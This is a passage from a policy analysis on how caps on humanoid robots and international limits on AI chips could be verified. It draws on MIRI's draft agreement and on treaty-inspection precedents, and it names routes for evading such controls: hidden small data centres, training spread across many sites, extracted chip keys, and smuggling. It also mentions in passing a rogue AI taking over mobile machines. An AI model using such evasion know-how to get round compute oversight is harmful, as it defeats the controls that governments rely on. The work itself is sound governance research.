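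Manufacturers also disagree about what a humanoid is. Agibot sells some robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which Unitree says are not humanoids. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree would still claim first place if the ranking included only robots with two legs. The dispute is currently about marketing, but under a cap on legged robots it would determine whether Agibot needed permits for a large part of its range. Such a cap would also give other companies a good reason to switch to wheels. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) notes that several Chinese manufacturers are already developing wheeled designs, which may be cheaper and more stable in workplaces with flat floors.

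### China's share of the market

Published estimates of China's share of humanoids range from just over 80% to 97%. The lowest comes from Counterpoint, which estimated that companies installed about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, more than 80% of them in China (Gizmochina, 2026). That figure counts robots by where they are used, and some Chinese robots are used abroad. Estimates of Chinese companies' share of the humanoids made or shipped in 2025 are a little higher: about 85% from Barclays, 84.7% from a Chinese report that Liao cites, and 90% from Liu.

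The 97% figure covers the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global and the industry group that Liao describes both arrived at it, although one counted about twice as many robots as the other. The increase from 2025 is plausible because Chinese output grew so quickly. If foreign companies made 10 to 15% of the 13,000 humanoids that Omdia counted for 2025, they made roughly 650 to 975 every six months. In the first half of 2026, a 3% share of 19,100 robots would be about 570. Foreign production could have fallen only slightly while China's share rose by 7 to 12 points.

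American companies make so few humanoids that estimates of their output depend heavily on the source. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics together delivered only about 450 last year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Chinskie firmy produkują już tysiące humanoidów rocznie. Ameryka i Europa nie nadążają*. But Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint attributed nearly 5% of 2025 installations to Tesla alone, which would be almost 800 robots. Tesla uses its humanoids in its own factories, so installation counts may include robots that delivery counts leave out.

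### Whether the concentration will last

The industry has become more concentrated as it has grown. Counterpoint estimates that the top five makers had 73% of installations in 2025 and 86% of shipments in the first half of 2026, though installations and shipments aren't quite the same measure. The planning agency's warning of a bubble suggests that many of the smaller Chinese makers will fail or merge. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) already reports some consolidation among makers of service robots.

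The history of industrial arms is less reassuring, because the leading suppliers changed quickly. Chinese suppliers provided 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. In those four years, companies that had led the business for decades lost the majority of their largest market. The trend paused in 2025, when installations by foreign suppliers rose by 27% and those by Chinese suppliers by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). A list of the manufacturers worth watching would need frequent revision. For humanoids it has already changed, as Tesla was in the top five for 2025 but Galbot had replaced it by the middle of 2026.

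Governments are also giving other countries reasons to build their own robots. In 2026 the United States banned imports of new foreign humanoids, and China announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences. An Omdia analyst told Liu that the American ban was unlikely to slow the Chinese makers, who are looking to Europe instead. But the ban protects any American company that can build a factory, and car makers such as Tesla and Hyundai can afford one. China's dominance will probably last for several years, because its makers have low costs, state support and suppliers close by, though the dominance of two particular companies seems much less secure.

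Even if the top five companies keep their share of the market, growth could make the smaller makers important. Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship half a million humanoids worldwide in 2030. If those outside the top five still had 14% of the market, they would ship 70,000 that year, at least four times as many as the world made in 2025.

### What final assembly needs

A company that buys its parts can assemble humanoids in almost any large, dry building with a level floor. Workers check the deliveries, bolt the joints, each containing a motor, gears and sensors, to a metal frame, and run cables through the limbs. They then install the battery, computer and cameras. Technicians load the software and calibrate the joints and cameras so that the robot can locate its hands. They test the robot for some hours, either hanging from a frame or walking around, then fix whatever fails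 and pack it in a crate.

Assembly uses ordinary tools: electric screwdrivers set to a fixed torque, small presses, hoists, soldering equipment and test benches. A factory that makes electric scooters, washing machines or hospital beds already has most of them. Assembly needs no furnace, clean room or chemical plant, so it leaves none of the signatures that make a steelworks or refinery easy to recognise from a distance.

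A robot factory also doesn't need an unusual amount of space. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that rate, a factory making 10,000 a year would cover about 111,000 square feet, or one and a half football pitches, and one making 1,000 a year would fit in a small supermarket. Even if the estimate is too optimistic and the factory needs three times the space, it would still look like any other warehouse.

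Any estimate of staff and power is rough. If each robot takes 40 hours to assemble and test, a factory making 10,000 a year would need about 220 people. If testing each robot took ten full charges of a two-kilowatt-hour battery, the charging would use about as much electricity in a year as 20 American homes. Lighting and heating the building would probably use more. Shipments would also be modest, at 40 crates per working day, enough to fill one or two lorries.

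It is hard to know which buildings to inspect, though an inspector inside a robot factory would know at once what it made. An industrial country may have tens of thousands of similar buildings, and the businesses in them change every few years. The incoming parts are more distinctive than the building, and a company that cuts its own precision gears needs specialised machine tools, which would narrow the search considerably.

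Large violations are also much harder to hide than small ones. At the same density, making a million humanoids a year would need 11 million square feet. The violator could use a few enormous plants, which would attract attention, or 100 buildings of the size described above. Splitting production would keep each site ordinary but require more managers, more deliveries and about 22,000 workers in total, any of whom might reveal the violation. If inspectors had only a 3% chance of finding each building each year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But the robots made in the first few buildings could be at work before the rest opened.

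### Automation without robots

Factories could become fully automatic even if a government perfectly enforced a cap on robots, because simple, specialised machines that people seldom call robots already produce most of the movement in factories. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in *Toward deep automation*. He considers humanoids too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production.

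Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each at its own workstation and carrying out all 1,000 motions. Or it could use a line of 1,000 simple devices, each of which performs one motion and passes the product on. If the robots and the devices move at the same speed, both factories finish an average of one product in the time a single motion takes. But Drexler supposes that a simple device typically costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, so the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

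These figures are round numbers for illustration, and robots have become cheaper since he wrote. He cites a robotic hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, while Rzeczpospolita reports that whole Chinese humanoids now often sell for less than $16,000 to $20,000. But cheap humanoids have worse hands than the one he describes, and even if his cost ratio were off by a factor of ten, the line would still be 100 times as productive for its cost.

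A line like this is worth building only for products made in very large numbers, because someone has to design and build the 1,000 devices first. Drexler calls that design work a costly bottleneck and expects AI to begin removing it. AI would design the special machines, while computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers would make their parts. Some jobs, such as assembling a one-off machine, would still need human-like dexterity, but he thinks they are rare enough for people to keep doing them.

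A device that makes a single motion falls outside IFR's two-axis definition of a robot, so a factory with thousands of these devices might report no robots. Plan A's permit price would strengthen the incentive to build such factories, because a $200,000 permit would make a $20,000 humanoid eleven times as expensive, while the simple machines would need no permit.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to stop a hacker or a rogue AI from taking over millions of mobile machines, automatic production lines are a much smaller worry, because they are bolted to the floor. A cap meant to keep AI dependent on human workers would be much weaker, since an economy could replace much of its human labour with fixed machines while staying under its robot quota. It would still need mobile machines for building sites, mines and repairs, where the work changes every day. A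 government that wanted to limit automation itself would have to count all industrial machinery, and no inspectorate could examine every conveyor and press.

### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine's wartime drone industry is probably the best real test of whether a determined opponent can find and stop dispersed production of simple robots. The country made very few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In October 2024 President Zelensky said it could make 4 million a year and had contracts for 1.5 million that year. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and by then officials put the number of manufacturers at around 500.

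Most of these machines are quadcopters that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and many cost a few hundred dollars. A small team can assemble them at ordinary tables from motors, circuit boards, cameras and batteries, many of which are made in China. Because of the danger of attack, companies spread the work over several sites so that if a missile destroyed one, the others could continue. They used basements and rented commercial premises, kept the addresses secret, and moved when they thought someone had discovered them.

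Russia has satellites, informants inside Ukraine, and large numbers of missiles and long-range drones. It has hit some drone workshops and repeatedly struck a large, well-publicised plant that the Turkish company Baykar was building near Kyiv. Ukraine's drone production still rose every year. The attacks destroyed equipment, killed workers and forced companies to spend money on moving and duplicating their operations, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much higher production would have been without them. A shortage of money appears to have limited production more than the attacks did. In 2024 Ukraine had contracts for well under half of the drones it said it could build.

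This is discouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a cap on robots, but humanoids would be harder to make this way than drones. A quadcopter's four motors turn its propellers directly, without gears. A humanoid has dozens of joints, most of which need precise gears, and it takes much longer to assemble and test. Basement workshops could assemble humanoids from finished joints but could not make the joints, so a secret industry would depend on a smaller number of suppliers. Its finished robots would also accumulate in places where people might see them, whereas Ukraine's drones go to the front, where many are destroyed within weeks.

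The Ukrainian government also supported its drone makers, so it had no need to search for them. It bought most of what they made, helped to finance them and protected them as well as it could. A company hiding robots from its own government would have none of this help, and its employees, landlord and bank could all report it. The Ukrainian case is therefore a much closer parallel to a government secretly breaking a treaty than to a company breaking a national law.

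Inspectors would have an easier task than the Russian air force in one respect, because they would need only convincing evidence of a country's total output to show that it had broken a cap. Russia needed the exact address of each workshop, and then had to hit it before the company moved. Ukraine's leaders announced the country's total to attract foreign money and orders, but a government that was breaking a treaty would have to hide both its workshops and the number of robots they made.

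## Why advanced chips are easier to watch than robots

Advanced AI chips like the H100, known as AI accelerators, can't be made in workshops like the ones that build Ukraine's drones. They come from one of the most concentrated industries in the world, and at some stages of production inspectors would have only one company to watch. Accelerators are harder to watch after they are sold, because they are small, valuable and easy to move.

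### Accelerators and ordinary computers

The world makes more than a billion phones and roughly 250 million personal computers a year, too many for any inspectorate to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to accelerators and cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million worldwide, about the number of personal computers made in a month.

An inspector who opens a server can recognise an accelerator by its large store of fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI computing. Writing a legal definition is harder, because no sharp line separates accelerators from powerful graphics cards for gaming. The November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) deals with this by setting a limit on computing capacity. It covers any cluster of chips that could train or run AI models and exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, even if the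 manufacturer sold the chips for another purpose.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 H100s would take about 50 to 160 consumer machines. No household will have that many by accident, but a large gaming café might. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that has yet to be written. Phones, home computers and the processors inside robots would mostly stay outside the system.

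### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. Over several months, machines coat the wafer, print patterns on it with light and etch them, layer after layer, until it carries about 60 chips the size of the H100. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which MIRI thinks only two or three plants can run.

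Inspectors could make their first count at these plants by recording the wafers that enter production and the working chips that come out. The weak point is that some chips on every wafer are defective, so a dishonest factory could report good chips as defective too. The draft would therefore count a defective chip as a working one until the monitoring body certified its destruction.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. Inspectors at the packaging plant can compare the number of memory stacks that arrive with the number of accelerators that leave. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so a plant that takes in five million stacks should send out about a million H100s, minus breakages. To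 hide 50,000 accelerators, someone would have to falsify the processor count, the packaging record and the delivery records of a separate memory company.

Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the accelerators into servers, and the buyers install them in data centres. The draft would have inspectors follow each accelerator through sale, transfer and installation. Each country would keep a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved any AI chips. This stage involves many more companies than the earlier ones, so there are more places for a chip to go missing.

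The draft would halt AI chip production at any plant whose output inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this fallback makes control of new chips technically feasible today, because there are so few plants to stop. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be large because the plants belong to some of the world's most valuable companies. Robot assembly has no comparable point at which production could be halted.

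### An older argument about chip factories

People proposed controlling computing through chip factories well before the present AI boom. Around 2012, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating the factories. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Brain emulation, which some people considered dangerous, would need enormous computing power.

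His evidence was mostly about cost and concentration. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Twenty companies could manufacture an older generation of chips, with features of 130 nanometres, but only five could manufacture the newest, at about 20 nanometres. He expected strong economies of scale to keep concentrating the industry, as they have at the leading edge.

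He also described how easily production could fail. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory plant dropped for less than a tenth of a second. The plant took two days to return to full operation, its output for the quarter fell by 20%, and world output of that kind of memory fell by 7.5%.

This fragility makes a secret factory less plausible, though it does not by itself make chips traceable. A plant that loses weeks of output to a brief power disturbance needs a large and very steady power supply (as much as 65 megawatts in one of Branwen's examples), ultrapure water and specially built clean rooms. Branwen contrasts this with illegal drugs, which people can make in small, simple laboratories. He also notes that counterfeit electronics usually come from legitimate factories running unrecorded shifts. For chips, too, hidden output from a declared plant seems a more realistic worry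 than a hidden plant. But the leading factories already run day and night, so a secret batch would have to displace chips that a customer was expecting.

### What the proposals would monitor

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own a cluster of that size. The summary compares it to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

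The threshold also fits the draft's limits on training, the process of building an AI model from data. The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval above 10²². Running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored would therefore need

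10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the banned amount. It would pass the lower limit in about a week. MIRI expects a threshold of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and chose it partly because anything lower would be harder still.

The main text gives countries 120 days to find all their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The appendix has a slower timetable, in which inspectors would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would need two years to register the rest. The slower timetable looks more realistic, and inspectors would still reach most of the chips early because a small number of large facilities hold the vast majority of them.

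Some of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set different thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations a second (about 100 H100s), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the threshold at 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s). The highest of the three thresholds is therefore about 60 times the lowest. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are, and six would track production. Only three would send inspectors into chip factories, and two, including Aguirre's, contain no measures for finding hidden facilities.

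The accelerators could also report their own locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away. The check depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer from an approved location. Better protection for the key is still being developed, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

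### Finding chips that nobody declared

The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) claims that auditing the major suppliers would let the United States and China confidently measure how many chips exist. Auditors would subtract the chips that visible AI projects declare from those in the suppliers' production and sales records. This should work well for chips made after the audits begin.

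Monitoring is less certain for chips that companies have already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small companies whose names are known. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for ten data centres with 100,000 accelerators each. Government auditors with legal powers should do better than an outside research group, but knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total.

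Inspectors would therefore also have to search for buildings. Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the most visible sign of a data centre. The table shows how this sign becomes harder to see as sites get smaller. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the equipment and MIRI's calculations of training time.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
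|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days |
| 16 | About 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs the cooling system of a very large building but only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses a kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

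Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Their figure comes from one small open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program for recognising data centres. The program detected all those above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore provides no evidence about data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller data centres.

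Electricity records could narrow the search if utilities cooperated. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them drawing far more than 10 megawatts. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of similar customers.

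All these estimates are for owners who aren't hiding anything. A determined government could disguise or suppress many of the physical traces. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. Builders, technicians and suppliers would know about a project of that size, and some might talk.

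Satellites alone couldn't enforce a limit as strict as the draft's. The smallest site they reliably find could complete a banned training run in little more than a day, and a site the size of a shipping container could do it in four months. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records. But if they tracked every new accelerator from the start of an agreement, they would have to search only for those already hidden. Hidden robots might be able to help build more robots, but accelerators can't make more accelerators, so the hidden stock could not grow, and MIRI puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years.

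### The record on smuggling

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone can track chips after they are sold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Such a wide range suggests that the tracking has been poor.

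Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators. According to the department, people involved had falsified shipping papers and put another company's labels on the chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the defendants had used dummy servers to deceive auditors.

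At $500,000 for 16 H100s, the Texas case would involve about 5,000 chips. That is 0.5% to 5% of MIRI's smuggling estimate, so even a major prosecution accounts for little of the trade. If the allegation about dummy servers is true, inspectors would also need to check serial numbers or switch machines on rather than just count boxes.

Factory records can mislead inspectors too. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company, so TSMC knew how many chips it had made but not who would end up with them.

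The US government leaves much of the checking to the companies that sell the chips. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, an opinion piece from August 2025, argues that this isn't working because the companies put sales first and the responsible agency lacks staff, technology and money. It describes as welcome a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for violating controls on chip design technology. Banks face much larger fines for failing to check their customers. TD Bank paid almost $2 billion over weak controls on money laundering, about 20 times as much as Cadence. The deterrence inequality implies that a chip seller facing small fines and a low chance of detection has little reason to examine a profitable order closely.

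The controls also changed while the cases were under way. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. This record is therefore weak evidence about how an international agreement would perform, particularly one in which China helped count the chips. In the published cases, smugglers diverted chips that a manufacturer had recorded, rather than obtaining them from a secret factory. That supports the proposals' emphasis on tracking chips all the way to the data centre.

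### What could end the advantage

A threshold stays useful only while dangerous AI needs more computing than the threshold allows. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, about five H100s could do work that takes 16 today after one year, and a single H100 could do it after two and a half. An ordinary PC, with a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, could do it after about three and a half to four and a half years. A project that needs a visible 10-megawatt site today would fit in a shipping container in a little over four years.

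Threefold a year is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold on its own. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers and considers it morally undesirable to try. MIRI would instead restrict research into more efficient training, although it says such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors would then have to watch researchers as well as chips, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the case for controlling computing, because the limit could lose its effect even if the factories were perfectly monitored.

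Developers could also spread training over many sites. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s would have 960 chips in total, enough to reach the draft's banned amount in about 12 days if they lost no time communicating. In practice they would lose a lot of time, because training moves large amounts of data between chips. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and would restrict research into distributed training. But inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as distributed training improves, developers could also use consumer graphics cards, which few proposals would track.

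New chip makers would weaken the chokepoints more slowly. China already makes notable AI chips with its own supply chain, and American export controls give it a strong reason to expand. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would have more plants to visit but could use the same methods. If it stayed out, watching TSMC and ASML would reveal little about Chinese output. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen considered China unlikely to accept limits on its chip industry and cited a Chinese chip designer's forecast of parity with Intel by about 2031.

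Falling thresholds would also make older factories more important. If developers can do dangerous work with less computing, they can use less advanced chips, which more companies know how to make. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret chip plants are infeasible today and will probably stay so for some years, but could eventually become practical. Even then, a plant would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

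## Inspecting factories that have been declared

Under the proposals for AI chips, inspectors would count most of the world's output at a handful of plants. Robot factories are too numerous and scattered for that, so inspectors enforcing a cap would have to go from site to site. Governments have already tried site-by-site inspections for missiles, centrifuges and chemicals.

### What inspectors do at a factory

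The owner first declares the factory's address, floor plan, products, stock and capacity. Inspectors then visit to establish a baseline. They count every finished and half-finished robot, record the serial numbers, and work out the real capacity from the slowest step in production. Suppose that step is testing, and the factory has 20 test stands, each of which takes eight hours to test a robot. Running day and night, the factory could test 60 robots a day, or 21,900 a year. If its quota is 10,000, inspectors might seal half the stands.

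A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can remove without leaving damage. Someone can still break it to use the stand, but the next inspector will see the damage. Cameras record the stands still in use. Together, the seals and cameras give inspectors an unbroken record, which they call continuity of knowledge, so they can rely on an earlier count instead of starting again.

Inspectors can also count what leaves the factory, by standing at the gates or installing scales and scanners there. Auditors then check whether the numbers add up. If a factory began the year with 400 robots, built 10,000, shipped 9,700 and scrapped 100, it should have 600 left. If inspectors find 450, then 150 are missing. An owner who kept extra robots out of both the production and the shipping records would pass this test, so auditors also need records that the owner doesn't control, such as electricity bills and suppliers'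 invoices.

Surprise visits make all of this harder to fake. If each robot fills one crate and a lorry carries 20 to 40 crates, removing 500 unrecorded robots would take 13 to 25 lorries. An owner could arrange that with five days' notice, but probably not with five hours'.

### Watching the gates of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the two countries had three years to destroy their existing ones. To check that neither was making more, each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant in the other country. DTRA, the American defence agency that later took over this work, describes the checks as intrusive and unprecedented.

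American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which was legal but had a very similar first stage. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the inspectors could tell the missiles apart without entering the plant. They patrolled the perimeter and watched the gates day and night, which the treaty allowed for up to 13 years. When a railcar big enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and image the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could also have a canister of their choice opened.

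The openings alone would have been a moderate deterrent. If the plant had shipped 50 missiles in a year and five were forbidden, eight random openings would have had about a 60% chance of exposing at least one of the five. The imaging system was meant to check the missiles that weren't opened.

Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States was assembling nothing that could be mistaken for a banned missile, so it offered this plant for reciprocity. At Votkinsk, 30 Americans lived on about two and a half acres, worked 12-hour shifts and had to ask permission a day in advance to leave the compound.

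Gate monitoring suits robots less well than missiles. A missile is hard to take apart and needs a special railcar, but a worker could send out a humanoid's legs in one crate and its torso in another, labelled as spare parts. Gate inspectors would also miss any robots that a factory kept to work inside it, as Tesla does. Inspectors could tolerate a much larger error with robots, though, because missing a few hundred under a cap of millions would matter far less than missing one nuclear missile.

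The treaty also shows the danger of watching a single plant. The gate monitoring ended in 2001, when the 13 years ran out. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it with a cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* covers the dispute. The missile came from a different manufacturer in a different city, so inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk would not have seen it even if they had still been there.

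### Monitoring centrifuge parts in Iran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. Two of its hardest parts to make are the rotor tube, the cylinder that spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between sections of the tube. Fairly small workshops can make both, so these workshops are more like a robot factory than the Votkinsk plant was. Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put cameras and seals on the equipment that made these parts. Its inspectors could check that Iran was making them only for purposes the deal allowed.

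This lasted for about five years. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops. The cameras went on recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. Later that year the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told member governments that the agency was becoming less confident that it could maintain continuity of knowledge, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and will not be able to restore it.

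Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and knew that they held more than 20,000 centrifuges. They did not know how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Robot inspectors could end up in the same position. If the owner of the factory with 20 test stands shut them out for 16 months, about as long as Iran withheld access before it removed the cameras, they could not tell from their own observations whether the factory had made no robots or 29,000. Invoices and staff records might narrow the range, but the owner could have altered them in that time.

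In June 2025 Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA found from satellite images that the attacks had hit buildings used to make centrifuges or their parts in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A second round of attacks began in February 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank, points out that these attacks hit the Karaj workshop again, and complains that the IAEA does not report what it has seen of the condition of known workshops. Satellite images can show whether a workshop is still standing but reveal little about how many parts it makes.

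By June 2026 the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran was still making them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it also did not know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants was. Iran had announced that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

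The position had barely changed by November. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September but no other facility, and in the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran said in a letter of February 2026 that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal inspections impossible.

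An agreement on robots could treat any loss of access as a violation, so that other countries could respond without waiting for proof of hidden production. This might not restore access, though. Other governments knew from February 2021 that Iran was refusing access to its workshops, and inspectors still could not get in more than five years later.

### A lottery for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting so many ordinary factories. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites that its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), may visit. Most make products such as plastics, pesticides or medicines. A plant is open to inspection if it makes more than 200 tonnes of common organic chemicals a year, because similar equipment might be able to make a nerve agent.

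In a typical year before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections. It inspected the most worrying plants most often. The few plants allowed to make small amounts of warfare agents, for research or medicine, could expect a visit every two or three years, and those handling close precursors of such agents about every five. Around 170 inspections went to the more than 4,000 ordinary plants, so each had about a 4% chance of inspection in a year, close to the 5% in the earlier example of robot factories.

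A computer program chooses the ordinary plants by a weighted lottery. The convention lists three factors that should affect a plant's chance of selection: a fair spread of inspections between countries, what the OPCW knows about the plant and its activities, and proposals from member states. The inspectors give five days' notice and normally spend no more than 24 hours at the site. They check that the plant matches its declaration and look especially for signs of banned agents.

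The convention also limits each country to three of these visits a year plus 5% of the number of its declared sites in the less sensitive categories, up to a maximum of 20 visits. A country with 20 such sites can receive up to four visits, or one for every five sites. The maximum is reached at 340 sites, and a country with 1,000 receives at most one visit for every 50. If a robot treaty copied this rule and China had 3,000 of the world's 5,000 robot factories, inspectors could visit fewer than 1% of China's factories each year.

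Chemical inspectors also have an easier task, because a trace of a nerve agent is evidence of a violation whichever day they find it. A robot inspector who sees 30 legal humanoids on an assembly line learns almost nothing about the year's total. The inspector would need production records for the whole year, which are hard to check in 24 hours. The convention's short visits would therefore work better for a ban on certain kinds of robot than for a cap on the number produced.

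### How many inspectors a robot cap would need

A more ambitious scheme would visit every declared factory. Suppose there are 5,000 of them, and a team of four spends three days at each one every year. That comes to

5,000 × 4 × 3 = 60,000 inspector-days.

If each inspector spends 150 days a year at factories, the work requires 400 inspectors. The table compares this with some real inspectorates, using rounded figures.

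| Inspectorate | Sites | Inspectors | How often they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF gate monitoring | One plant in each country | Up to 30 per plant | Continuously |
| OPCW, industrial sites | About 5,000 | Fewer than 200 | About 240 visits a year |
| IAEA, worldwide | About 1,300 | Fewer than 300 | About 3,000 visits and other checks a year |
| US meat and poultry inspection | More than 6,000 plants | About 7,000 | Daily, and continuously during slaughter |
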